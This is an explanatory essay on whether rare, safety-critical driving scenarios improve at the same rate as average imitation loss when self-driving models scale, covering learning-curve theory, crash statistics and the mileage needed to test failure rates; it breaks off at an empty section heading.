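# Whether rare, safety-critical driving improves with scale as average loss does

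## Average loss, crash risk and what "the same rate" means

A self-driving vehicle needs software that decides, several times a second, where to go next. One way to build it is imitation learning, in which engineers record people driving and train a neural network to predict what the driver did next. The network's prediction error, called its imitation loss, falls as developers add recordings, enlarge the network and use more computation for training. In several published experiments, the loss falls along a smooth curve, called a "scaling law", which lets developers estimate how much a larger training run will reduce it.

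The curve shows average loss, and most of the data behind that average is uneventful driving. Many of the moments that matter for safety are unusual, such as a car cutting in late or a scooter falling over in front of the vehicle. They make up so little of the data that they hardly affect the average, so years of falling loss may not show whether the vehicle has become better at avoiding crashes. That has to be measured separately. The claim that "rare scenarios improve at the same rate as the average" also needs to be defined, because it has at least three meanings and can be true in one sense but false in another.

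### How the model learns

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical motion-forecasting model from the robotaxi company Waymo. The model receives five seconds of data on the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. It then predicts how eight road users will move over the next eleven seconds, one short step at a time. Each step comes from a fixed list of small displacements ("motion tokens"), so predicting a path works much like predicting the next word of a sentence.

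At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token on the list. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that matches the recording. A probability of 61% gives a loss of 0.5, 37% gives 1.0, and 0.67% gives 5.0. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, write the general problem as optimising an expected value over the distribution of the training data, so every example has equal weight, however much was at stake in it. They divide the data into normal events, which contribute almost nothing to learning about safety, and rare safety-critical events, for which they use an illustrative share of one in a million. Waymo trained in batches of 512 examples, so at that rate a safety-critical example would appear about once in 1,950 batches. Liu and Feng also point out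 that the critical group has to include near-misses as well as crashes, since a model needs examples of danger avoided. They add that much of a recording that ends in a crash may be ordinary driving.

### Measuring the error

Average displacement error, or ADE, expresses prediction error in metres. It is the mean distance between the predicted position and the recorded one over the T time steps of a path:

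ADE = (1/T) × Σ (distance between predicted and recorded position at step t)

A model can predict several possible futures, so Baniodeh and colleagues sample 64 paths, merge them into 12 representative ones and report the error of whichever comes closest to the recording (minADE). Because minADE counts only the closest path, the other eleven could all run into a parked lorry without changing the score. They also report a version that weights each path's error by its probability.

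ADE doesn't account for what lies between the two paths either. A prediction one metre too far to the left scores one metre whether that metre is empty road or contains a cyclist. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset of unusual scenes, also object that the recording contains only one future when several would have been reasonable. If the human driver steered left around some debris, a model that steers safely to the right gets a large error.

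ADE and imitation loss are both open-loop measures. They compare the model's predictions with a recording, and the predictions don't affect what happens next. Training is similar, because the model predicts each step from the recorded previous steps instead of its own. In a closed-loop test, the model acts on its own predictions. In Waymo's version, it drives for 30 simulated seconds among a mix of replayed and simulated road users. Ten times a second, it generates 128 candidate plans, picks one close to the consensus (with a calibrated preference for making progress) and executes only the first tenth of a second before planning again. A small error puts the vehicle somewhere the human driver never was, and the model has to continue from there.

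Closed-loop scores are a more direct measure of safety, but they can also count failures other than collisions. Baniodeh and colleagues count a scenario as failed if the model causes a collision or gets much less far or much further along the route than the human driver did. A vehicle that drives much too slowly therefore adds as much to the failure count as one that causes a collision.

Researchers disagree about how well open-loop results predict closed-loop ones. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports a close power-law fit between the amount of data and open-loop error (a correlation of −0.963 on logarithmic axes), but its closed-loop measures followed different patterns and did not keep improving indefinitely with more data. Baniodeh and colleagues found that open-loop and closed-loop results improved together. They attribute earlier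 mismatches to comparisons between models that differed in architecture, size and training objective at once, whereas their own study changed only the scale. Their point about confounding is fair, but an improvement in both overall results doesn't show whether collisions became less frequent.

### What a power law claims

A power law relates error to scale by

error = a × D^(−b)

where D is the amount of data (or computation) and b is the scaling exponent. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and b is its steepness. With b = 0.3, ten times the data halves the error. With b = 0.1, halving it takes about a thousand times the data.

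Real curves tend to flatten, and Baniodeh and colleagues fitted theirs much better after adding a constant, the irreducible term:

error = L∞ + a × D^(−b)

More scale shrinks the second part but does not change L∞. The constant may reflect human unpredictability, since no model can know whether the driver ahead will change lanes on a whim. Baniodeh and colleagues list other possible causes, including repeated passes over a limited dataset, overlap between training examples and information lost between the vehicle's sensors and the model, but do not settle which is right. Whatever the cause, a minimum prediction error does not imply a minimum crash risk, because a driver who cannot tell whether the next car will pull out can still leave room for it.

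### How rare crashes are

Crash records for human drivers give a sense of the scale on which failures have to be measured. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, reports 3.29 trillion vehicle miles in that year. The number of fatal crashes is a full census, and the other two crash counts are estimates. The third column below shows miles divided by crashes. The last column instead uses the number of vehicles involved, which the National Safety Council (NSC) tabulates from the regulator's figures. It is the better comparison for a single driver, since a collision between two cars counts as one crash but involves two drivers.

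| Severity | Crashes in 2024 | Miles per crash | Miles per vehicle involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reported | 6,180,241 | 533,000 | 301,000 |
| Non-fatal injury | 1,676,700 | 1.96 million | 1.07 million |
| Fatal | 36,297 | 90.8 million | 59.2 million |

Many minor crashes are never reported to the police. Including unreported crashes, the NSC estimates a total of about 13.1 million, or roughly one every 250,000 miles.

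The benchmark also changes from year to year. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.34 in 2022 to 1.19 in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) estimates 1.10 for 2025. A later NHTSA release, *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 for the same months of 2025.

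Waymo's scaling study drew 541 million training examples from 5.6 million miles of human driving. At the national average rates, a driver would have about 19 police-reported crashes over that distance and roughly a one in ten chance of a fatal one. Waymo's safety drivers and routes are not average, so the true numbers will differ, but under any plausible correction crashes would still be a tiny fraction of the data. Showing statistically that a model's crash rate is as low as the human rate takes even more miles.

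### Splitting the average

Suppose every test example belongs to some scenario type s, such as lane keeping or an unprotected left turn. Write p_s for that type's share of the examples and L_s for the average loss within it. The aggregate loss is then

L = Σ p_s L_s

Crash risk is a similar sum with an extra weight, w_s, for how much danger a unit of loss carries in that type of scene:

R = Σ p_s w_s L_s

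This assumes that risk within a type changes in proportion to loss. That is a simplification, as the example of the cyclist and the empty road shows, but it is enough to illustrate the problem.

Motorcycles have little weight in an average over all miles driven on US roads, but they account for a much larger share of deaths. Based on the mileage and death counts in *Quick Facts 2024*, motorcycles covered 0.7% of vehicle miles in 2024, and motorcyclists made up 16% of the people killed.

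Suppose routine driving makes up 99.9% of a driving model's data, and more training lowers the loss there from 1.0 to 0.5. The other 0.1% consists of rare scenes, where the loss stays at 5.0. Average loss falls by 49.8%, from 0.999 × 1.0 + 0.001 × 5.0 = 1.004 to 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 5.0 = 0.5045. But if 90% of the crash risk came from the rare scenes, and risk falls in proportion to loss, total risk falls by only 5%, because only the other 10% has halved.

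| Change in the model | Aggregate loss | Crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine loss halves, rare loss unchanged | −49.8% | −5% |
| Rare loss halves, routine loss unchanged | −0.25% | −45% |
| Both halve | −50% | −50% |

In the middle row, perhaps the more worrying one, an improvement that removed nearly half of all crashes would change average loss by a quarter of one percent, and a developer choosing between models on that measure might well dismiss it as noise. Waiting for rare scenes to show up in the average would not help much either, because routine loss would have to fall about 200-fold before they made up half of the average, and an irreducible term could stop the fall long before that.

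The 99.9% is close to what Xu and colleagues found. Their automated search through 6.39 million miles of driving logs flagged 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, as unusual, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. The 90% is an assumption that affects the result. If rare scenes carried only half of the risk, the same model would cut risk by 25%. The fixed loss of 5.0 is also an assumption, and whether it holds is the empirical question.

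### Rare is not the same as dangerous

In the second sum, p_s and w_s are separate quantities, so w_s can't be inferred from a small p_s. Reversing is an example. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorted recorded trajectories by manoeuvre. More than 80% were straight driving or uncategorised, and less than 1% were reversing. Yet once the training set reached 5,000 scenes, the paper's imitation-trained models had no simulated collisions while reversing. There were few cases and the results were noisy, so this doesn't prove that the models reverse safely. Still, the same models hit other vehicles about 7% of the time across all manoeuvres, and at that rate a hundred reversing cases would have produced about seven collisions.

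Even scenes that reviewers flag as difficult mostly end without incident. Xu and colleagues' 0.03% is about 2,000 of the 6.39 million miles, and the average American driver would have had about 21 police-reported crashes over the full distance. A model could therefore improve a lot on unusual scenes overall but very little on the few that lead to collisions.

The missing weights, w_s, have to come from the machine's own failures and cannot simply be taken from human crash statistics. NHTSA attributes 30% of traffic deaths in 2024 to crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver and 29% to crashes involving speeding, with some overlap. Many human-driving deaths thus reflect the state and conduct of drivers, often on ordinary roads. A machine does not drink, and it may well fail where a sober person would not.

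### Three meanings of "the same rate"

Scaling studies usually compare exponents. By that measure, rare scenarios improve at the same rate as the aggregate if both curves have the same exponent b, which makes them parallel on logarithmic axes. The curves can still be far apart. For example, a model might fail in one of every 10,000 ordinary merges and one of every 100 merges past a stopped fire engine, with both failure rates falling at b = 0.5. Ten times the data would divide both rates by about three, and the fire-engine rate would stay 100 times higher however much data was added. Lowering it to the current rate for ordinary merges would take 10,000 times the data.

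A developer comparing a few training runs is more likely to look at percentage gains. If both error rates halved between the small dataset and the large one, the developer would conclude that they improve equally fast. That conclusion holds only over the range tested. For example, one error curve might have b = 0.3 and no floor, while another has b = 0.78 and flattens towards 40% of its starting value. Ten times the data halves both, so an experiment that stopped there would show the same improvement for each. Another tenfold increase reduces the first to 25% of its starting value and the second only to 42%, even though the second has a much larger exponent.

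A decision to put vehicles on the road depends on whether rare and routine situations reach an acceptable failure rate at the same scale. Whether they do depends on the exponent, the starting level and the floor, and on the acceptable rate itself, which differs between situations. If each situation may add at most one crash per 10 million miles, one that a vehicle meets every mile can go wrong no more than once in 10 million encounters, while one that it meets every 10,000 miles can go wrong once in 1,000. Rare situations can therefore have a higher failure rate per encounter, and some could lag well behind the average without doing much harm.

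But a thousand such situations, each within its allowed crash rate, would together cause a crash every 10,000 miles, about thirty times the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers.

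## What learning theory predicts for rare cases

How many rare situations a model still gets wrong depends on how far its training has progressed from common situations to rare ones. Learning theorists have calculated this for some very simple learners, and each calculation gives a scaling exponent for the part of the data that training has not yet covered. These learners don't much resemble a driving network, but their assumptions are few enough to check one at a time.

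### One example per scenario type

Suppose that driving consists of an endless list of scenario types, ranked from the most common to the rarest, and that the i-th type makes up a share p_i of all examples, where

p_i ∝ i^(−β), with β > 1.

This is a Zipf distribution. At β = 2 the hundredth type is 10,000 times rarer than the first, while at β = 1.25 it is only about 316 times rarer. A smaller β therefore means a heavier tail, with rare types making up a larger share of all driving. Suppose also that the model fails on a type until the training data contain one example of it, never fails on it afterwards, and learns nothing about it from other types.

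After T training examples, a type with share p has turned up about pT times. Types with a share above 1/T have probably appeared, and types with a smaller share probably haven't. The dividing rank I is the one where I^(−β) is about 1/T, so

I ∝ T^(1/β).

All remaining errors come from types beyond that rank. Their combined share of driving is

Σ p_i over i > I ∝ I^(−(β−1)) ∝ T^(−(β−1)/β).

The average error is therefore a power law with scaling exponent (β−1)/β. At β = 2 the exponent is 0.5. Ten thousand examples cover roughly the first 78 types and leave about 0.8% of driving uncovered. A million examples cover about 780 types and leave 0.08%, so a hundred times the data removes nine-tenths of the error.

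Hutter (2021) derived this result in *Learning Curve Theory* for a program that stores every labelled example and looks up the answer when the same case comes back. For each type of example, his exact formula multiplies the chance that the next example belongs to that type by the chance that the type was missing from the data so far, then adds up the results: Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^T. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), researchers studying how people learn debugging, assembly and repair work independently arrived at the same exponent.

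The power-law prediction depends mainly on the Zipf assumption. Hutter shows that if m types are equally common, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−T/m), and if frequencies shrink exponentially with rank, it falls roughly as 1/T. The curve also changes if the number of types is finite. Hutter tested the model on the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the different words occur only once. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first, but the error later fell faster than the fit because the supply of new words was finite. It is hard to say whether the number of driving scenario types is finite in any useful sense.

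### Late, sudden improvement on each type

The error curve for a single type looks very different from the smooth average. A type with frequency p is missing from T training examples with probability (1 − p)^T, which is close to e^(−pT). If a type makes up one example in a million, the model's failure rate on it, averaged over many possible datasets, is 90% with 100,000 training examples, 37% with a million, 5% with three million, and almost zero with ten million. On a logarithmic data axis, the curve is flat until about T = 1/p and then drops.

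A curve like that has no single scaling exponent to compare with the average, because its slope on logarithmic axes is pT, which changes as data is added. For the one-in-a-million type, the slope is 0.1 at 100,000 examples and 3 at three million, while the aggregate slope at β = 2 is 0.5. A developer would conclude from the first measurement that rare cases lag behind the average, and from the second that they improve much faster. Both measurements are correct, but neither is much help in predicting the effect of the next tenfold increase in data.

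Pooling the rare types gives a different error curve again. At β = 2, all types beyond the thousandth together make up 0.06% of driving. Error on this group barely changes until about 1.6 million examples, then falls with an exponent of 0.5, the same as the aggregate, because by then these types account for all the remaining error. So in this model, error on "rare scenarios" can stay flat, fall steeply or fall with the same exponent as the average, depending on how broadly the test defines "rare" and how much data the developer already has.

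*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to real neural networks. It proposes that prediction depends on many separate skills or pieces of knowledge ("quanta"), that a network either has or lacks each one, and that how often each is needed follows a power law. If each skill takes τ examples to learn instead of one, every drop in loss requires τ times as much data, but the scaling exponent stays the same.

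They tested this with an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with β = 1.4. In each subtask, the network received a string of bits and had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. As the training set grew from 10,000 examples to five million, average loss fell smoothly, while the loss on individual subtasks stayed high and then dropped, roughly in order of frequency, with the most common first. When the network trained on a continuous stream of new examples, a subtask of frequency p took time proportional to p^(−0.81) to learn, so one that was ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long, rather than the ten times predicted by the theory.

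Language models fit the picture less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of models of several sizes on about ten million pieces of text. On some pieces the loss fell abruptly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They take this to suggest that most predictions draw on several skills, but concede that the underlying learning may be gradual. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) contains a more general model in which networks learn skills gradually and in parallel, with Hutter's exponent as a limiting case. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports experiments on artificial tasks in which separate steps again add up to a smooth average, and easier levels improve before harder ones. The evidence seems stronger for the order of learning than for the sharpness of each drop.

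### If rarer scenes are more dangerous

The exponent so far describes average error. For crash risk, each type also has its danger weight, w. As an illustration, let w grow with rank as i^γ. The remaining risk is then

Σ i^(γ−β) over i > I ∝ I^(−(β−1−γ)) ∝ T^(−(β−1−γ)/β),

provided γ is smaller than β − 1. For any γ above zero, risk falls more slowly than loss.

At β = 2 and γ = 0.5, a type that is 10,000 times rarer than another is ten times as dangerous per encounter. Even this seemingly mild link between rarity and danger halves the scaling exponent, from 0.5 for average error to 0.25 for risk. A hundred times the data would cut average error tenfold but risk only about threefold.

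A heavier tail makes the effect worse. At β = 1.25, the same link between rarity and danger corresponds to γ = 0.31, which is above the limit of 0.25. The total risk would then be infinite if there were infinitely many types. With a finite number of types, it would shrink modestly with each tenfold increase in data, but would not follow a steady power law.

None of these values of γ comes from driving data. If most rare scenes were harmless, γ would be negative and risk would fall faster than loss.

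### Noise from ordinary driving

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, two executives at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argue that even the basic exponent is too optimistic. Their argument starts from the ambiguity of ordinary driving. Behind a slow lorry, a model that correctly assigns a 50% probability to each of overtaking and staying back is still corrected after every example towards whatever the driver did. These corrections average out to zero, but they keep the network's weights fluctuating.

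The argument uses an artificial dataset. Nine-tenths of the examples belong to one common type, which has two equally correct labels, and each example carries one of them at random. The other tenth follow a Zipf distribution over rare types, each with a single fixed label. A small network trains on this data by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights slightly after each example. The input has d dimensions, and each rare type has its own direction within its group. The network can classify a rare type correctly only if its weights move far enough along that type's direction.

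Each time the rare type appears, the weights move a fixed amount the right way. After T steps, this useful movement (the signal) is about pT. Meanwhile, the common examples push the weights back and forth at random. Only about 1/√d of a typical push falls along any one direction, and T random pushes add up to a distance that grows with the square root of T. The noise is therefore about √(T/d), and the ratio of signal to noise is

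pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td).

The network learns the type reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, which requires

T ≈ 1/(d p²).

A type that is ten times rarer now needs a hundred times as many steps. The rest of the derivation is unchanged. The last type learned has a share of about 1/√(Td), so its rank grows as T^(1/(2β)), and the unlearned share falls as T^(−(β−1)/(2β)), with an exponent half the size of Hutter's.

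| | β = 2 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent when one example is enough | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Data needed to halve the error | 4 times | 32 times |
| Exponent with noise from common examples | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Data needed to halve the error | 16 times | 1,024 times |

The same halving applies to the danger-weighted exponent. At β = 2 and γ = 0.5, it would fall from 0.25 to 0.125, so a hundred times the data would cut the risk by less than half.

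The input dimension d determines where the slower law begins. The network needs about 1/p examples to encounter a type even once, and 1/(d p²) is larger than that only for types rarer than 1/d. With d = 1,000, a one-in-a-million type needs about a million examples in the simplest model and about a billion in the noisy one. If Waymo's 541 million training examples were independent, they would contain that type about 541 times, which is more than enough for the simplest model but only about half of what the noisy one requires. With d = 1,000,000, the two estimates are equal. A real driving network has no single number that corresponds to d, so it's unclear which case applies.

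### How much the noise argument proves

The argument published by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (*Driving The Long Tail*, 2026) is closer to an estimate than to the rigorous proof they describe in a companion post from the same day. It compares the sizes of two sums for a network with one hidden layer, trained on minibatches of a fixed size. It also assumes that each rare type has an arbitrary label, so learning one type doesn't help with another.

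The estimate assumes that noise from common driving accumulates throughout training, and this step in particular needs more support. In the solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, the hidden units responsible for rare types switch off whenever the input is a common example. These are rectified linear units, which pass no correction to their incoming weights while they are off, so noise from common driving would stop reaching those weights once the network got close to that solution. The post has no calculation of how long the units take to specialise.

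Their own example doesn't support their further claim that the combination of a heavy tail and ambiguity creates "fundamental information-theoretic limits". The rare types have fixed labels, so Hutter's lookup program would learn each one from a single example, however noisy the common type was. Hutter also analyzed the case where all labels are noisy. The noise adds a minimum error and, for squared loss, an estimation error that falls as 1/T, but it doesn't change the Zipf exponent. If the slowdown is real, it comes from the training method, since the data contain enough information to learn faster. A developer might then be able to reduce it by training differently.

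Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, come close to isolating the disagreement. They study a simpler classifier with K classes whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. In idealised training, with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise, the classifier learns a class of frequency p in time of about (log K)/p. This gives Hutter's exponent, (β−1)/β, apart from logarithmic factors. They prove a similar result for SGD, but they measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), and their proof requires a smaller learning rate for a lower target loss. The number of examples needed could therefore still grow faster than 1/p. So the theorem doesn't refute the Mobileye estimate, but it suggests that any extra slowness comes from sampling noise and not from rarity itself.

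The training algorithm may also matter. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) compares ordinary gradient descent with sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient component, on a simple language model trained on Zipf-distributed data. Sign descent scales better when the tail is heavy enough (β ≤ 1 in the notation used here) and worse otherwise. An exponent derived for plain SGD may therefore not apply to the optimisers that developers use for large networks.

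Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would scale even worse than their small one, because the noise compounds from layer to layer. They don't test this, and there is some evidence against it for networks that grow mainly in width. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text. They inserted two artificial tasks at frequencies ranging from about a thousand instances per batch down to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. In the smaller ones, updates from ordinary text tended to undo what the network had learned from a rare example before the next one arrived.

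They also measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction needed for the rare task, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction. The overlap was 0.10 (spread 0.09) for a 20-million-parameter model and practically zero (spread 0.02) for a one-billion-parameter model. The Mobileye argument describes this kind of interference, but it fades as the network widens, much as the factor d in the formula would suggest.

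In the mathematical model of Huang and colleagues, a network of fixed width keeps the features that reduce average loss the most, ranked by frequency multiplied by usefulness. A rare feature that ranks below those is never learned, however much data the developer adds, so its curve stays flat, whereas Hutter's would eventually drop. Danger does not affect the ranking, so a feature needed to avoid a fatal crash gets no priority over one that slightly improves the prediction of ordinary lane changes. Huang and colleagues caution that they did not test extremely rare tasks, which would include most crash scenarios.

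### The missing factor of 10^40

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their small exponents with evidence from language models, citing the "Chinchilla" study for the finding that error falls with data at an exponent below 0.1. That figure better matches an older paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which reported exponents of about 0.095 for data and 0.076 for model size. The Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), reported fitted exponents of 0.28 for data and 0.34 for model size.

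Hoffmann's and Kaplan's exponents describe different quantities. Hoffmann's Chinchilla formula includes a term for irreducible loss, and its exponents apply only to the loss above that level. Kaplan's single-variable curves have no such term, which makes the same improvement look slower. Both choices are defensible, but a calculation that takes loss almost to zero must first subtract the irreducible loss, so the Chinchilla exponents are the relevant ones.

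The choice of exponent makes an enormous difference to extrapolations. At an exponent of 0.1, reducing error from 10^(−2) to 10^(−6) takes 10^40 times as much data, a figure given in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's companion post. At 0.28, it takes about 2 × 10^14 times as much. Both figures extend a fitted line far beyond the range of any experiment and apply an exponent from text to driving, so neither is a forecast. The curve may eventually steepen if the number of scenario types is finite, but if part of the error comes from human unpredictability, the total stops falling long before it reaches 10^(−6).

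Still, even a 10^14-fold increase in miles is far out of reach, since all driving in the United States in 2024 came to about 590,000 times the 5.6 million miles in Waymo's scaling study. If exponents for driving are anything like those for text, nobody will get from 10^(−2) to 10^(−6) by recording more miles alone.

A small measured exponent doesn't confirm the noise argument either. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that β = 1.25 gives an exponent of exactly 0.1, which they consider close to experimental results. But the simplest model also gives 0.1, at β = 1.11, and they report no measurement of β for driving. Without one, a curve of average loss is not enough to distinguish the two theories.

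Results from language models provide a rough check on the two formulas. Michaud and colleagues use the way loss falls with model size to infer a β of about 1.08 for the skills that text requires. With that value, Hutter's formula predicts an exponent of 0.077 over the course of training, and the Mobileye formula predicts 0.038. The measured values lie between 0.037 and 0.06, which if anything favours slower learning. However, Michaud and colleagues also estimated β directly, by grouping predictions that seemed to use the same skill, and got 1.24 with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. At 1.24, the formulas predict 0.19 and 0.097, both well above the measurements. β is therefore too uncertain for this comparison to distinguish between the formulas.

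Mobileye has a commercial interest in this debate. Both posts lead to Meteor, its alternative to plain scaling, which looks for types of scene where a model fails and supplies more examples of them. Mobileye's noise formula makes that approach look especially good. If a developer makes a rare type of scene ten times more common in training, the simplest model predicts that the network will learn it in a tenth of the steps, while Mobileye's formula predicts a hundredth. The argument may still be right, but Mobileye's stake in it is a reason to want an independent test of whether learning time grows as 1/p or 1/p². The toy experiment by Michaud and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it used unambiguous labels and large batches.

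### Skills that rare scenes share with common ones

All these derivations treat rare types as unrelated or nearly so, which is probably their weakest assumption. A model that has never seen a fallen motorcyclist may have learned from ordinary traffic to recognise people, brake for objects in its lane and check whether the next lane is free. If it can combine those skills, it may cope with a fallen motorcyclist the first time it encounters one.

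Suppose a dangerous scene combines a merge, which occurs in one example in 10, heavy rain, in one in 100, and a stopped fire engine, in one in 1,000. If these are independent, the combination occurs once in a million examples. A model that has to learn the combination as a separate type needs about a million examples to encounter it, while a model that can learn each element separately and combine them needs about a thousand, enough to encounter the fire engine, the rarest element. Researchers at the carmaker Li Auto report this kind of combinatorial generalization in driving models.

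Experiments with language models support the idea up to a point. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that already had the component skills improved significantly on a task that combined them after as few as 50 combined examples. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved a model's performance on problems with three to five parts when an earlier stage of training had included two-part problems. It brought no improvement when that stage had included no combined problems, even though the model could already solve every part on its own. In these experiments, at least, models needed some combined examples to learn to combine the skills they had.

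Theory that includes shared structure is less developed. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) starts from Hutter's model and then covers data generated by layers of reusable rules, somewhat as a grammar generates sentences. Performance on such data depends on how many rules a network can infer, not on how many of the possible inputs it has trained on. In the basic version, with v symbols, m ways of expanding each symbol and L layers, the learning curve turns downwards at about v × m^L examples. For ten symbols, four expansions and three layers, that is 640 examples. If each symbol expands into a pair, the same rules generate more than 160,000 different inputs, so the network would need to train on fewer than one in 250 of them.

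Driving may have this kind of structure, but a rule learned from common driving can also fail in a rare scene. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a model that decides whether to stop or go by copying the vehicles around it instead of responding to the traffic light or the obstacle. This shortcut works in nearly all recorded driving, so more ordinary data would strengthen it, but it fails when the other drivers are wrong or absent. The shared skill then causes the failure, and error on the rare scene could rise while average loss keeps falling.

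## How many tests a rare failure rate needs

Choosing between these predictions requires measuring failure rates, which for rare failures means running tests until some occur. A better model fails less often, so each improvement makes the next one harder to detect. This applies to both miles driven on a road and scenarios run in a simulator.

### The rule of three

Suppose a vehicle crashes λ times per mile on average, the rate stays constant, and one crash doesn't make another more or less likely. The number of crashes in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k crashes is

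P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

If a vehicle crashes at an average rate of λ per mile, the probability that it drives n miles without a crash is e^(−λn), which is 5% when λn is about 3. A vehicle with a crash rate above 3/n would therefore get through n miles without a crash less than 5% of the time. By this "rule of three", the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n miles or scenarios with no failures. With 95% confidence, 300 scenarios without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 1%, and 3,000 rule out a rate above about 0.1%.

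A clean record doesn't show how far below the bound the true rate lies. A model that fails once in 10,000 scenarios has a 97% chance of completing 300 without a failure, and a model that fails once in a million is almost certain to do so. A 300-scenario test can't distinguish the two models, although the first fails a hundred times as often.

Each failure raises the bound, to 4.74/n after one, 6.30/n after two and 17/n after ten. These figures hold only if the tester fixes the length of the test in advance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to shorten road testing, warns against extending a test after a bad result. Suppose a tester plans to drive 3/λ miles without a failure, where λ is now the highest acceptable rate, but sees one failure and extends the test to 4.74/λ miles. A vehicle with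 a failure rate of exactly λ would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Sequential tests let the tester check the results as they come in, but they do little to shorten testing for a vehicle that never fails. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 1% significance, the standard sequential test can finish sooner than the zero-failure test only if its designer accepts a more than 92% chance of rejecting a vehicle that meets the target.

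### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the zero-failure calculation to self-driving cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2013. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report was published, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. This showed only that the fleet's death rate was less than about 210 times the human rate.

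The 275 million miles are a minimum, and even a vehicle with half the human death rate would usually fail the test. It would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, with only a 22% chance of none. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the mileage needed for vehicles that crash. The figures below are for 95% confidence.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
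|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from the random error in a count of k events, which is about 1/√k of the count. A 95% margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. In the third row, "80% power" means that the test would detect a real 20% improvement four times out of five. With 50% power, 5 billion miles would be enough. Detecting a 5% improvement with 80% power would take 215 billion miles.

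Kalra and Paddock mention that it takes fewer miles to show only that the vehicle is not much worse than a human driver. If it is really 20% better, showing that it is at most 20% worse takes about 2.8 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all based their mileage estimates on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from an exact formula. It doesn't affect the 5-billion-mile figure much either, because a vehicle 20% better than a human driver would be involved in about 43 deaths over that distance, enough for the Gaussian approximation to be fairly good.

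The choice of benchmark matters more. With the 2024 rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, the zero-failure distance falls to 252 million miles, and with the 1.02 estimated for the first half of 2026, it rises to 294 million. If an operator instead counts the fatal crashes its vehicles are involved in, which human drivers have once every 59.2 million miles, the distance is only 177 million. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as exactly known and note that allowing for its uncertainty would add more miles.

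Waymo's driverless fleet had passed 200 million miles by February 2026, according to company milestones collected in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). A large commercial service can therefore reach RAND's distances. But RAND asked whether a developer could prove a vehicle safe before offering it to the public, and a fleet already carrying passengers doesn't meet that condition.

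Fleet mileage is also hard to use in a scaling study. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test miles support a reliability claim only if the vehicle ran the same version of the software throughout. A network trained on ten times the data is a new version, so its mileage count starts from zero.

### Using what engineers already know

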